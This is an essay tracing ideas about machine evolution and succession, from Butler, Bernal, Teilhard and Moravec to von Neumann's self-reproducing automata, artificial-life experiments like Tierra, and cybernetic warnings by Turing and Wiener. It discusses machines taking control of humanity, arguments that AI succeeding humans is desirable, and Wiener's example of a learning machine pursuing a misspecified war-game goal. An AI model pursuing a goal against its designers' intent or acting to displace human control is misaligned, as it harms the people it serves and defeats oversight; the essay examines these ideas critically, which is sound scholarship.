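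Wright and Campbell present machines as the next stage of evolution, but design drives their plots. None of the six works has an outcome that depends on some machines leaving more copies than others. *R.U.R.* and "The Metal Giants" have a revolt instead. One likely reason is that a revolt has leaders, happens at a definite time and can be staged, while selection takes many generations and needs no villain. Čapek, at least, wasn't trying to work out a theory of machines. When London critics focused on the robots, he replied that he was "much more interested in men", according to Seton Hill University's page on *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.

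The change to revolt has the drawback of making the danger seem to depend on hatred. A reader could conclude from *R.U.R.* that all would have been well if Gall had not altered the robots, but Busman's low prices would have put people out of work even if the robots had stayed placid.

Butler's version survived in some stories. In Laurence Manning's "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), alien robots laugh at humans for thinking they are masters of the machines they feed, tend and improve every year. Selection among self-reproducing machines is the main subject of Anatoly Dneprov's "Crabs on the Island", a Russian story of 1958. An inventor releases a metal crab that builds copies of itself, hoping that competition among the copies will produce better weapons. It does, and one of the evolved crabs kills the inventor simply to get the metal in his false teeth.

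There may be earlier examples in other languages. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English, and they warn of a possible bias towards gloomy futures because young white men wrote most of what they found. Taylor later found a Hungarian novel they had missed, Frigyes Karinthy's *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), which appeared four years before Čapek's robots. In it, Gulliver visits a planet of musical machines, where six or seven work together to build each new one. They check every part so carefully that no fault gets through, which would leave very little variation for selection to act on. Among the works surveyed so far, Čapek is the only early writer to take human control of machine reproduction seriously, but Taylor expects that more stories remain to be found.

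## Machines as the next stage of humanity

Campbell's last humans think of the machines that will outlive them as their children, and some scientists have seriously held the same view. They accept Butler's forecast that machines, or something built from machines, will become dominant on Earth, but they don't consider this a defeat. They argue that humanity has changed before, and that what matters about it is its minds, knowledge and projects, which could all continue in other bodies.

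### Tools as added limbs

Butler himself put forward an early form of this view, two years after he had called for war on the machines. "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts") appeared in The Press on 29 July 1865, and its narrator attributes it to a late glass of hot whisky. The narrator argues that a monkey once learned to carry a stick, and that over millions of years the habit changed its descendants until they walked upright. They handled more things, so they had more to think about, and their minds grew along with their bodies. The narrator defines a tool as a limb that its owner has added on purpose. A railway train, for example, is a foot that five hundred people can own at once, and a human being is a "vertebrate machinate mammal". Bees, the narrator says, have no good hands and add no limbs, so to human eyes they stay the same from century to century.

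Butler claimed that natural selection had preserved machines as new human limbs, so that each generation was born into a society already equipped with ploughs, ships and printing presses. In this view, a person and their equipment evolve as one unit, so a better machine makes the human more capable and is not a rival to fear.

Butler reasoned that if machines are limbs, the rich have far more limbs than the poor, and he thought this physical difference greater than any difference between races. He considered a man who can set a thousand horsepower in motion a more highly organised creature than a man who can command only one, but added that this didn't make him a better one.

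Butler's comparison of machines to limbs works better for an umbrella, which does what its owner wants, than for a machine that makes decisions. In his article, the rich man's wishes direct all of his many limbs, and the argument does not address a limb with aims of its own.

### Bernal's plan for the body

The crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed moving the extra limbs inside the body. His short book *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929) made a lasting impression on writers about the future. Taylor and Dorin note that the science fiction author Arthur C. Clarke called it the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made.

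Bernal complained that a civilised worker's limbs use nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food, although the worker lives more and more by thinking. He expected change to begin with an accident in which some eminent physiologist breaks his neck and has to choose between giving up his body and his life. Bernal wrote that experimenters had already shown with a dog that a brain can stay alive if it is supplied with fresh blood. Nerve signals are electrical, so surgeons could join the nerves to apparatus that carries messages in and out.

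If the first patients found this life tolerable, people might routinely have the operation after an ordinary life. They would spend 60 to 120 years in their natural bodies, with plenty of time for dancing, poetry and love. Then they would go through surgery and retraining, like a caterpillar in its chrysalis. Each would emerge as a brain in a short, rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart, lungs and digestion. The eyes would look into an optical box connected to telescopes and microscopes, and crab-like manipulators would replace the hands. Such a person might live for 300 years, or perhaps 1,000.

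Once a nerve can drive an electrical device, the device can also drive a nerve in another person's brain, by wire or radio. Bernal thought that minds connected in this way would gradually form a compound mind. Older members would pass their memories and feelings into the common stock before they died, so the compound mind could outlive all of them. Later, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells too, leaving none of the old substance, though Bernal believed the new life would keep all of the spirit.

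Every step in this sequence starts from a living person, so Bernal's cylinders have a better claim to be human than a robot from Čapek's factory. Bernal saw that people might prefer to keep their bodies and work the same instruments from outside. He answered that a transformed man is at least better off than a dead one, and that the unaltered body must sooner or later limit what people can do. He was less confident about the mind, which the operation is supposed to save. The mind evolved together with the body, and he admitted that altering one would affect the other in unpredictable ways and might "wreck the whole organism".

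Bernal wanted planning to replace natural selection, which is slow and can only adapt parts that already exist. In his example, part of a fish's gut became a swim bladder and later a lung, though biologists now think swim bladders evolved from lungs. He thought surgeons could also reuse existing parts, but in a wider range of ways. He also expected people to make artificial life, but to let it evolve freely only as an experiment.

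Bernal brings selection back when he turns to space. The Earth catches only about one part in two billion of the Sun's energy, so he imagines people moving out to use the rest. They live in hollow globes ten miles across, made mostly from asteroids and each home to twenty or thirty thousand people. A globe reproduces by building another, which stays attached until it can support itself. As the globes multiply, they come to differ in their designs and colonists, and they compete for sunlight and asteroid material. Eventually the pressure may drive some adventurous colony out of the solar system.

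If new globes resemble the globes that built them, they meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Suppose globes of one kind put all their spare energy into building and double in number every 50 years, while globes of another kind use some of it for research and double every 60. After 600 years, one globe of the first kind has become 4,096 and one of the second has become 1,024. Nobody has planned this four-to-one majority, even if the people inside each globe plan everything they do. Bernal left open whether the compound minds would merge until only one remained or multiply and come into conflict, though he thought the distances of space made many minds more likely. Selection between minds could continue if there were many, but it would stop if only one remained.

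### A human zoo

Bernal thought his scheme, or something like it, had about an even chance of happening. He doubted that everyone would take part. Scientists and people who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might remake themselves while the rest enjoyed peace, plenty and the appearance of freedom. By the time the majority noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to stop it.

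Bernal saw two obstacles to such a split. Scientists felt loyal to the rest of humanity and would have been shocked to hear that they were founding a new species. They also needed a growing number of technicians and had to recruit talent from every part of society. He expected both obstacles to weaken as scientific bodies grew richer and more independent.

Bernal wrote that the altered humans might reduce the numbers of those left behind, in what he called self-defence, or might move into space and leave them the Earth as "a human zoo", run so cleverly that its inhabitants never realise they are under observation. The altered humans therefore continue humanity only for those who join them, while everyone else falls into roughly the inferior position that Butler's 1863 letter had predicted for the whole species.

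### Teilhard's thinking layer

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, expected humanity to unite. In *The Formation of the Noosphere* (1947) he argued that other species branch and grow apart, but that human groups merge again because they can reflect and communicate. In his view, they together form the noosphere, a layer of thought around the Earth, on top of the layer of living things. Its heredity works mainly through schools, libraries and laws, which store far more than chromosomes could.

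Teilhard gave machines a central place in this picture. Other animals turn their own limbs into tools, such as hooves or pincers, and can then do little else with them. People make tools that are separate from their bodies, so they remain free to do other things. Each new machine also depends on existing ones, and Teilhard concluded that all of them were joining into "a single, vast, organized mechanism". Radio and television already linked people's minds, and electronic computers were beginning to speed up their thinking. He saw the whole system as a brain under construction, with people as its thinking parts.

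Teilhard even welcomed the unemployment that Eliot's narrator had dreaded. Machines had put tens of millions of people out of work, but he thought every pair of hands they freed also freed a brain for research, and that it was absurd to send those people back to tend machines. Eliot's cheerful Trost had offered similar comfort, but it holds only as long as research needs human brains.

Teilhard expected the process to end, perhaps after several million years, when humanity had a single mental centre. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published posthumously in 1955, he called this end the Omega Point, a supreme consciousness, close to or identical with God, that gathers individual minds without dissolving them. He told readers who feared for their freedom that teammates or lovers become more themselves by uniting, provided that sympathy rather than force brings them together.

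This is a form of directed evolution, which moves towards a goal because intelligent agents steer it or because nature tends that way. Teilhard believed in both. In *The Place of Technology in a General Biology of Mankind* (1947), he explained the natural tendency by supposing that all matter has a trace of inner life, too faint to notice in simple things, just as iron may radiate at every temperature but glows only when hot. The more complex the matter, the stronger its inner life. People and machines joined across the planet are more complex than any one person, so they should support a higher consciousness. But this consciousness also gives people a choice of direction, and he thought they could not work out which to take through better organisation alone.

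Natural selection gives Teilhard no reason to expect the Omega Point. Selection requires a population in which some members leave more copies than others, and the Earth has only one noosphere, with no rivals or offspring. His prediction therefore depends on evolution having a built-in direction.

In a well-known and scathing 1961 review of *The Phenomenon of Man*, the biologist Peter Medawar attacked Pierre Teilhard de Chardin's claim that evolution moves toward greater consciousness. On Medawar's reading, Teilhard argued that evolution is the basic process of the universe and that nothing wholly new appears in it, so consciousness must have existed in some form from the start. Evolution is then the growth of consciousness, and Teilhard took the growth of nervous systems as proof. Medawar objected that Teilhard set aside plants, which have no nervous systems, and had trouble accounting for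 insects. He joked that the trend holds in every line of descent except those in which it doesn't occur. Medawar granted that evolution often produces more complicated genetic instructions, but saw no reason to call this consciousness and found no scientific evidence that evolution has a main track.

Teilhard also had scientific admirers. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote the introduction to the English edition and praised Teilhard's disciplined speculation, though he could not follow him in reconciling evolution with the supernatural side of Christianity. A later defence in Science Musings (2002) concedes that the theology is fuzzy but argues that the noosphere now looks prescient and that other writers, among them the physicist Eric Chaisson in *Cosmic Evolution*, have since treated the direction of evolution more rigorously. Vidal (2021) calls the noosphere almost synonymous with the "global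 brain", which researchers still study.

The defence supports the claim about a network, since people and computers all over the world now exchange information, but it doesn't support the claim that evolution has a direction. If life began about as simple as life can be, the most complex creature on Earth would tend to become more complex over time even if each lineage were as likely to lose complexity as to gain it. This increase is therefore weak evidence that evolution has a goal, and it can't show that machines and people will one day share a mind.

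### Moravec's mind children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similarly hopeful conclusion without appealing to a cosmic tendency. In *Mind Children* (1988), he notes that people inherit both genes and culture. Culture changes much faster but still needs human beings to carry it, though machines are taking over more of that work. He predicts that when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA "will find itself out of a job". He calls this a genetic takeover, in which the human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

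In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec estimated that a computer needed a billion calculations a second to match the retina, and about ten thousand times as many to match the whole brain. He used the growth of computing power to forecast robots with the abilities of reptiles by 2010, mammals by 2020, primates by 2030 and humans by 2040.

In Moravec's account, machines displace people through competition but improve mainly through design. In *After Life* (1989), he looked forward to a culture that breaks free of its "Darwinian roots" as descendants design their own cleverer offspring. He hoped that people, who can see a little way ahead, would help guide an evolution that had until then been blind.

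Moravec thought the replacement of humans by machines was desirable as well as inevitable, according to Charles Platt, who profiled him in *Superhumanism* (1995). The best case for his view is that machines could preserve more of us than children do. Children inherit half of each parent's genes and none of their memories. After ten generations, a descendant carries on average about a thousandth of any one ancestor's genes. Much of what a person has learned dies with them, which Moravec considered a devastating waste, and a machine could keep all of it. Parents are usually glad when their children surpass them, so if machines carry more of us forward than children do, it seems arbitrary to be horrified when machines surpass us.

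People who didn't want to leave the future to their machine heirs could join them by uploading, or transferring their minds from their brains to computers. In the best-known version, a robot surgeon simulates the brain one thin layer at a time, checks each simulation against the original and then removes the tissue, while the patient stays awake. Moravec considered this a way to survive, but critics can answer that the patient has gradually died and left a copy. Uploaded people would still be subject to evolution. Because anyone can copy a program, those most willing to copy themselves would soon outnumber the rest.

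The view still has prominent supporters. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that digital minds or augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity. He argued that no authority can act for all humanity, that researchers will eventually understand intelligence and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He suggested that people can choose whether to see such beings as offspring and take pride in them, or as strangers and feel horror.

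But calling a machine our offspring does not change how it behaves. Moravec relied on a stronger claim, quoted in The Futurist (1999), that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". Descent alone can't guarantee this. A human child has the same kind of brain as its parents and usually spends years in their care, whereas a machine has only what its makers and training manage to put into it.

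*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey, discusses cancers that spread from one animal to another, such as the facial tumours of Tasmanian devils. Each of these cancers began as an animal's own cells and then evolved as a separate lineage, harming the species it came from. The tumours are descendants of their hosts in a much stricter sense than a robot could be of its builders.

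A defender of machine heirs can reply that human values drift too, and that our great-great-grandchildren may appal us. This is a fair objection to demanding heirs exactly like ourselves, but it doesn't show that every heir is equally good. The case for machine successors therefore depends much less on ancestry than on alignment, the agreement of an AI system's behaviour with what the people concerned intend or value. Even if the heirs were well aligned, there would still be the question of what happens to people alive at the time. Parents expect to grow old and die before their children take over, and few would accept being pushed out early because their children were more capable.

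### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg have considered whether people and AI might become parts of a single evolving organism. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) summarises their paper. Rainey and Hochberg start from earlier mergers in the history of life, in which two microbes combined to form the complex cell, cells formed bodies, and some insects formed colonies that reproduce as units. They see possible beginnings of another merger in people's growing reliance on AI for memory and decisions, and in AI's influence on who finds a partner or a job. In the future they sketch, humans would provide energy and reproduction while AI handled the information.

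Dependence isn't enough for this, however close it becomes. Rainey requires that the combination of human and AI should itself have offspring. Lewontin's three conditions must then hold for the combinations themselves. He compares three ways in which people and AI might be joined:

- AI systems last for a long time and shape human lives without reproducing. Retraining lets them keep what they have learned, which resembles Lamarckian inheritance. They can change which humans do well, but no human–AI combination has descendants, so Rainey's conditions are not met.
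- AI systems reproduce and evolve on their own, and then form partnerships with people. Their interests may conflict, so the partnership needs some way to punish or exclude cheats.
- Parents hand AI on to their children. If every child received a system derived from the ones its parents used, the pair would have a line of descent even though nothing in human DNA had changed.

Rainey considers the inherited AI the clearest candidate for a new individual that arises from within one lineage. It would evolve slowly, because human generations are long. With the 10% advantage used earlier, a favoured combination would take about 50 generations, or 1,250 years at 25 years a generation, to rise from 1% of the population to just over half.

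Companies could move faster. They compete and differ, but ordinarily they don't reproduce. Rainey suggests that this could change if a firm's routines, training and decisions were written into an AI system. Its owners could copy the system to a new site and hire new people to work with it, creating a daughter company much like its parent. Competition would then favour the combinations of people and AI that copied themselves most reliably, and these would tend to hire and keep employees who followed the system's instructions.

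Such a merger might not leave humans in charge. When two microbes formed the complex cell, one gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, and that having created AI "would confer no protection". Hochberg is less worried and describes such a change as "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", since the parts also lost some autonomy in earlier mergers, which produced more stable forms of life. But a more stable whole could still be worse for humans who would rather have stayed independent.

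Both researchers think institutions will matter more than the technology. Inherited AI would need a dependable rule for passing systems from parents to children, and a government that could impose such a rule could also forbid it. Companies that copy themselves would be harder to stop, because each new copy could make money for its owners.

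## The proof that machines can reproduce and grow more complex

Butler's steam engines, Bernal's globes and Moravec's robots would all have to make machines at least as complicated as themselves, but an old objection held that no machine could. A lathe, for example, is more complicated than the parts it turns. John von Neumann put the objection more exactly in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a paper he gave at a symposium in September 1948. If machine A can build machine B, then A must contain a complete description of B, plus the equipment to read it and carry it out. By this argument, A needs everything that B has and something more, so each generation of machines should be simpler than the last. As late as 1959, the geneticist Lionel Penrose acknowledged, in a passage reprinted in Scientific American's *Machine Is Designed to Reproduce Itself*, that people might class a self-building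 machine with "perpetual motion engines".

Self-reproduction seems to face an even worse problem. If a machine contains a complete description of itself, that description is one of the machine's parts, so it must include a description of itself, which must include another, and so on without end.

Yet organisms reproduce without losing complexity, and von Neumann noted that over long periods of evolution they have even grown more complex. He worked out the design of a machine that would do the same, which showed that it was possible in principle.

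### Builder, copier and controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among an unlimited supply of loose parts. In June 1948 he described eight kinds of part to a group of friends in Princeton. Four of them handle signals. The others are a rigid girder, a muscle, a device that welds parts together and a device that cuts them apart. He warned that the choice of parts matters, because a reservoir of finished robots would leave nothing to explain, and one containing only atoms would turn the problem into one of chemistry.

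Alan Turing had shown in the 1930s that a single computing machine can imitate any other if someone feeds it a coded description of the other machine. Von Neumann extended this from calculating to building. His universal constructor can build any machine, itself included, from a coded description, which takes the form of a long chain of parts that works like a punched tape. The constructor has three units:

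- A, the builder, follows a description and assembles the machine described.
- B, the copier, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- C, the controller, switches the other two on in turn.

None of these units can reproduce by itself. But suppose that someone gives the combination A + B + C a description of A + B + C, which we can write as φ(A + B + C). Reproduction then takes three steps:

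1. C switches on A, which follows φ(A + B + C) as a set of instructions and builds a second A + B + C. The new machine has an empty slot where its description should go.
2. C switches on B, which copies φ(A + B + C) mark by mark.
3. C puts the copy into the slot and releases the new machine, which is now identical to its parent.

The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions and then as text to copy, which prevents the infinite regress. The description covers the builder, the copier and the controller. It does not have to cover itself, because the copier can duplicate it without interpreting it, just as a person can photocopy a recipe in a language they cannot read.

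Living cells work the same way. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024) point out in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* that a cell copies its DNA without interpreting it, and separately carries out the instructions in it to make proteins. Biologists learned this only after von Neumann had worked out his design.

Von Neumann also considered a machine that would build a copy of itself while inspecting its own body, without a separate description. He thought this would be harder, because a machine's parts connect in every direction and it is difficult to track which ones have already been copied. Such a machine would also pass on any changes to its body, including improvements, so its inheritance would be Lamarckian. In *The Next Evolution*, the last chapter of their history of self-reproducing machines, Taylor and Dorin note that several researchers doubt such machines would copy themselves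 reliably.

### How offspring can be more complex than their parents

A machine that copies itself exactly escapes the rule that complexity must fall, but its descendants never become more complex. To allow for that, von Neumann added a fourth unit, D, which can be any machine at all. Suppose that D is a drill and that the parent has no drill but carries a description that includes one:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) → (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

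The child has a drill, and so will all its descendants. The extra complexity was already in the description, as a defender of the old objection could point out, and von Neumann said that the builder can make something larger than itself only if it gets correspondingly larger instructions. But descriptions can change by accident, and then nobody has to supply the new instructions.

The effect of the accident depends on where it occurs. If the parent bends its drill, its children still get straight ones, because the builder works from the description, not the parent's body. If a mark changes in the part of the description that covers A, B or C, the child will probably be unable to reproduce, and the line ends. But if the change is in the part that covers D, the child gets a different drill, D′. It also gets a copy of the altered description, so the grandchildren have D′ as well.

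These machines meet all of Lewontin's conditions if some drills also help them reproduce faster. Sayama and Nehaniv report that in 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv tested machines of von Neumann's type in simulation. Some changes to the description were fatal, some were harmless and passed to the offspring, and some made a lineage more complex. But the researchers made these changes deliberately, so the test showed which changes such machines can inherit, not which would arise by chance.

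### The threshold

In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann concluded that machines have a critical level of complexity. Below it, they can make only machines simpler than themselves, so each generation is simpler than the last. Above it, they can make machines as complex as themselves or more so, and the process "can become explosive". He guessed that a machine built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of them to reach that level.

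*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that he had no clear definition of this threshold and suggests a modern one: the length of the shortest description of a machine that can reproduce itself.

No single number for the threshold could be right in every setting, though, because, as Taylor and Dorin observe, a machine can be simpler if it leaves more of its reproduction to the laws of its environment. A growing crystal, for example, needs no builder or copier. A machine that controls the process itself has to be more complex, but it can reproduce in a wider range of places.

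A machine above the threshold can still build machines simpler than itself, and if simpler machines take less time to build, they may multiply faster than more complex ones.

### What von Neumann did not prove

To make the argument rigorous, von Neumann replaced the reservoir with an endless grid of squares. Each square is in one of 29 states and changes according to the states of its neighbours. He had not finished the design when he died in 1957, and his editor, Arthur Burks, worked out how to complete it. One machine with its description would fill about 200,000 squares, according to *From Idea to Reality*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history. That was far too large for the computers of the 1950s, and a somewhat simplified version first ran in 1995.

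The proof is about what can exist in a world with simple, fixed rules. Von Neumann promised definite answers on construction and self-reproduction in such a world, but wrote that the question of whether machines could evolve from less to more efficient types was still too vague to answer in the same way. He had shown that a more complex machine can descend from a simpler one, but not that selection would produce it.

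Von Neumann deliberately left several practical problems out of the proof. His machine needs no fuel, and its parts are always within reach. It cannot repair itself, which Taylor and Dorin think would leave it very vulnerable to damage. Von Neumann knew how hard it would be to add self-repair. In the 1948 paper, he noted that organisms can keep working despite faults and correct them at leisure, while engineers designed computers to make every error obvious so that a person could intervene immediately.

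He did not try to explain where the first machine would come from either. He said that the existence of living things is "a miracle of the first magnitude", and that their ability to reproduce only makes it less surprising, because once there is one of them, there will soon be many.

The proof also gives no reason to expect conflict with people, because it assumes a reservoir of unlimited parts, where one machine's offspring take nothing from anyone else. Logic cannot settle whether real machines would compete with people for land or energy. Von Neumann did remove the most basic objection to Butler's forecast, that machines could never reproduce.

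### Blocks and numbers that copy themselves

Other researchers started with the simplest things they could get to reproduce. Lionel Penrose and his son Roger used blocks. In their simplest version, loose blocks of two shapes lie in a tray, and shaking the tray does not link them. But if someone adds a pair that is already hooked together, shaking produces more pairs, because the first pair tilts the blocks that bump into it so that they hook together in the same way. Two blocks can link in two ways, and each kind of pair produces only its own kind.

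The blocks have heredity, but they can pass on very little because there are only two possible kinds. They also depend heavily on people, since the energy is supplied by hand and the Penroses cut the blocks.

Nils Aall Barricelli, a Norwegian-Italian scientist, had already tried something with more room for variation. His world was a row of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number. At every step, a number n stays where it is and is also copied n squares away, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. When two different numbers try to enter the same square, a new number appears there, which counts as a mutation. Barricelli tried various rules for choosing the new number. If we suppose that it is the sum of the two, and start with a 2 and a 3 side by side, the first three steps go like this:

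| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 3 | | | | | | | | | |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | | 3 | | | | | | |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | | 5 | | | 3 | | | |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | | 5 | | | 3 | | 5 | 3 |

At step 2, the 3 in square 2 and the 2 in square 3 would both enter square 5, so a 5 appears there instead. At step 3, the new 5 reproduces five squares further on.

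Barricelli worked through such cases by hand on graph paper. The numbers reproduced, mutated and adapted to their surroundings until they settled into a stable state. He complained that however many mutations occurred, they would never become "anything more complex than plain numbers". A number passes on only its value, and a 500 is no more complex than a 5. His numbers satisfied the conditions for natural selection, which shows that those conditions are not enough to make anything more complex.

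Barricelli got further by making reproduction harder. Under his new rules, a number could reproduce only if another number was in a particular place nearby, and that second number determined where the copy went. A lone number could no longer spread, but a group in the right arrangement could sustain one another. In 1953 he began running the new rules at night on the computer that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. Groups formed by themselves and reproduced as wholes. He called them symbioorganisms, after the theory that the genes of a cell descend from organisms that once lived independently. They repaired damage, exchanged numbers with one another and evolved through thousands of generations, with one dominant kind succeeding another. When he set successful kinds against each other, he found that evolution had made them better at surviving.

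Parasites also appeared. The helper rule allows them, because a number can use a neighbour as its helper without helping it in return.

### Tierra and its parasites

The rules of Barricelli's simulated world copied his numbers automatically. In Tierra, a system that the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, each creature is a computer program that has to copy itself. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes it briefly. Ray wrote the first self-copying program by hand and released it into a simulated computer. He set no goal for its descendants, which mutated and competed for memory and processor time.

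Ray's original program, the ancestor, was 80 instructions long. Soon 45-instruction programs appeared that had lost the copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. These parasites could not reproduce alone, so they became rare whenever their hosts did, and some hosts evolved resistance to them.

The parasites succeeded largely because they were short. If every instruction takes the same time to copy, a program of 45 instructions can make nine copies in about the time that one of 80 makes five. Programs that did their own copying also became shorter, and Ray found one of only 22 instructions. Nobody had made small size a goal, but it helped programs spread, as one would expect from selection, so they became simpler rather than more complex.

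Something similar happened on a grid like von Neumann's. In 1984 Christopher Langton designed a small loop of squares that copies itself exactly, and in 1999 Hiroki Sayama published a version, the evoloop, that could evolve. When evoloops collide, their inherited instructions sometimes change, and loops that fail dissolve and leave room for others. Smaller, faster loops took over. Sayama and Nehaniv add that the loops kept evolving long after they reached the smallest possible size, with much more genetic variety than researchers had first thought.

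### Replicators from random programs

Ray and Langton built their first replicators themselves, so they left open von Neumann's question of where the first one comes from. To look for an answer, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The programs were in a version of Brainfuck, a minimal programming language, in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. In each round, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it again. A program in this language can overwrite itself and its partner, so both could change. As in Tierra, the researchers set no goal for the programs.

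At first very little happens. Then, in some runs, a program appears that copies itself over whatever partner it gets, and its copies take over. If their number doubled every round, they would fill the whole population in only 17 rounds. Replicators took over within 16,000 rounds in about 40% of 1,000 runs.

The researchers tested whether these replicators had been there from the start. They stopped another 1,000 runs after 128 rounds, and replicators had taken over in only three. This doesn't rule out early replicators, because a single one can easily get overwritten. When the researchers planted one they had written themselves, it took over in only 22% of short runs. They also switched off random mutation, and replicators then took over about half the time. They concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

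Two years later, a team with some of the same members revised that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a replicator as soon as it appears, even if it never spreads. With programs interacting as before, they had to check about 5 million on average to find the first replicator. They needed about 29 million when they generated programs purely at random, but only about 450,000 when half of the random bytes were instructions. Random generation can therefore find replicators in fewer programs than interaction does, but replicators need interaction to take over, because a program that never meets another has nothing to copy itself onto.

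One in 29 million is a little worse than the odds of guessing three particular bytes. Replicators are this common because a single instruction in the language copies a byte, so a replicator needs little more than a short loop around it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried a language called SUBLEQ, in which the shortest replicator they could write took 60 bytes, and a variant of it in which the shortest took 25. The odds of guessing 25 particular bytes are about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Replicators often took over when the researchers planted one, but none arose by chance in billions of program runs.

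So the first replicator needs no designer if its surroundings make copying easy enough. But people designed these surroundings, and a factory that must find its own metal and power would need a much longer program, which is less likely to arise by chance.

### Whether they keep growing more complex

The measure of complexity that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use jumps when replicators take over the population. It is high, roughly, when a text contains many different characters but compresses well. Thousands of copies of one short program fit that description, so the jump is a good sign that something is copying itself. But it is little evidence of what the copies can do, which is what von Neumann meant by complexity.

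The takeover itself is less informative than what happens afterward. In one of their experiments with another language, Forth, several kinds of replicator were still competing after 20,000 steps. In a different Forth experiment, in which all the code shared one long strip of memory, replicators kept changing but stayed broadly similar. Very short replicators sometimes appeared, and these hardly changed at all. The researchers describe Tierra's evolution, too, as interesting but limited. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the programming language is fixed in the random-program experiments, whereas in Barricelli's approach the rules of interaction can also change.

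Selection adds an ability only if the ability leads to more copies, and in a computer's memory only faster copying reliably does that. Researchers have tried to make other abilities lead to more copies too. In Avida, a successor to Tierra, programs get extra running time for doing calculations. Barricelli had tried something similar in 1959 and 1960. When two of his symbioorganisms competed for the same square, they had to play a simple board game for it, using part of their own numbers as a strategy. In several runs, more of them came to play with some skill. But this moves the experiment closer to breeding, because a person has decided which skill to reward. A later critic quoted in *From Idea to Reality* also objected that Barricelli's game could not evolve along with its players. His results varied from run to run, and in at least one a parasite appeared and disrupted its host's progress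 at the game.

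## Warnings from cybernetics that learning machines would escape human purposes

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine did not learn, and Ray's programs improved only from one generation to the next. A machine that learns can improve without reproducing. Between 1950 and 1965, the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good all warned that such machines might escape human control, which shifted the concern from reproduction to learning.

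### Turing's child machines

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared the teaching to evolution. The machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, and changes in it correspond to mutations. The experimenter, rather than natural selection, decides which changes to keep, so the process is a form of breeding. Turing hoped it would be faster than evolution, because natural selection is a slow way to measure advantages and an intelligent teacher can do better.

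Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester. He asked his listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider what would follow. Intellectuals would object for fear of losing their jobs, he said, though they would probably have plenty to do trying to understand the machines. Once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should expect them at some stage "to take control", as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

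Butler's machines improved through reproduction, but here they improve because they are immortal and can talk to each other. When a human expert dies, a student has to spend years learning the same things again. A machine that never dies keeps what it has learned, and if it can teach other machines, one machine's discovery can reach all of them without anybody building a new one, so improvements can accumulate without heredity. The experimenter is also no longer the judge, because the machines are now learning from each other.

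Turing borrowed Butler's conclusion and his habit of treating machines as a rival species. In another BBC talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he compared being overtaken by machines to being overtaken by pigs or rats, except that rats would need millions of years and machines might need less than a thousand. He left out Butler's explanation of how machines gain a hold on people, in which stokers serve the engines and manufacturers dare not stop improving them. Superior intelligence is not enough by itself to gain control, since the best player in a chess club doesn't usually end up running it. Turing did mention that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but he didn't explain how people would recognize those moments.

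Jack Copeland, who edited the talk for *The Essential Turing* (2004), dismissed its vision of the future as comic-strip stuff. Turing liked to provoke, but he had been making similar points since 1947, and he told his radio audience in May that it was reasonable to be anxious about the danger. He probably took the possibility seriously, though he made little effort to show that it was likely.

### Wiener on wrong goals and slow people

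Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, coined the name cybernetics for the study of control and communication in animals and machines in *Cybernetics* (1948). In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) complained that people laughed at Butler's prediction because they believed a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He thought the machines of Butler's day had been much less hazardous because they had only power. The new ones could learn, and he gave two reasons to fear them.

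One warning is that a machine pursues the goal it has been given, which may not be the goal people had in mind. Wiener expected that armies would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear missiles. Such a machine would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. A war game needs rules for deciding who has won. If the rules give a point for every enemy base destroyed and take nothing away for cities lost at home, a plan that destroys ten bases and loses every city beats a plan that destroys eight and loses none. A machine that picks the first plan is working correctly, and a better learner would find such plans more reliably.

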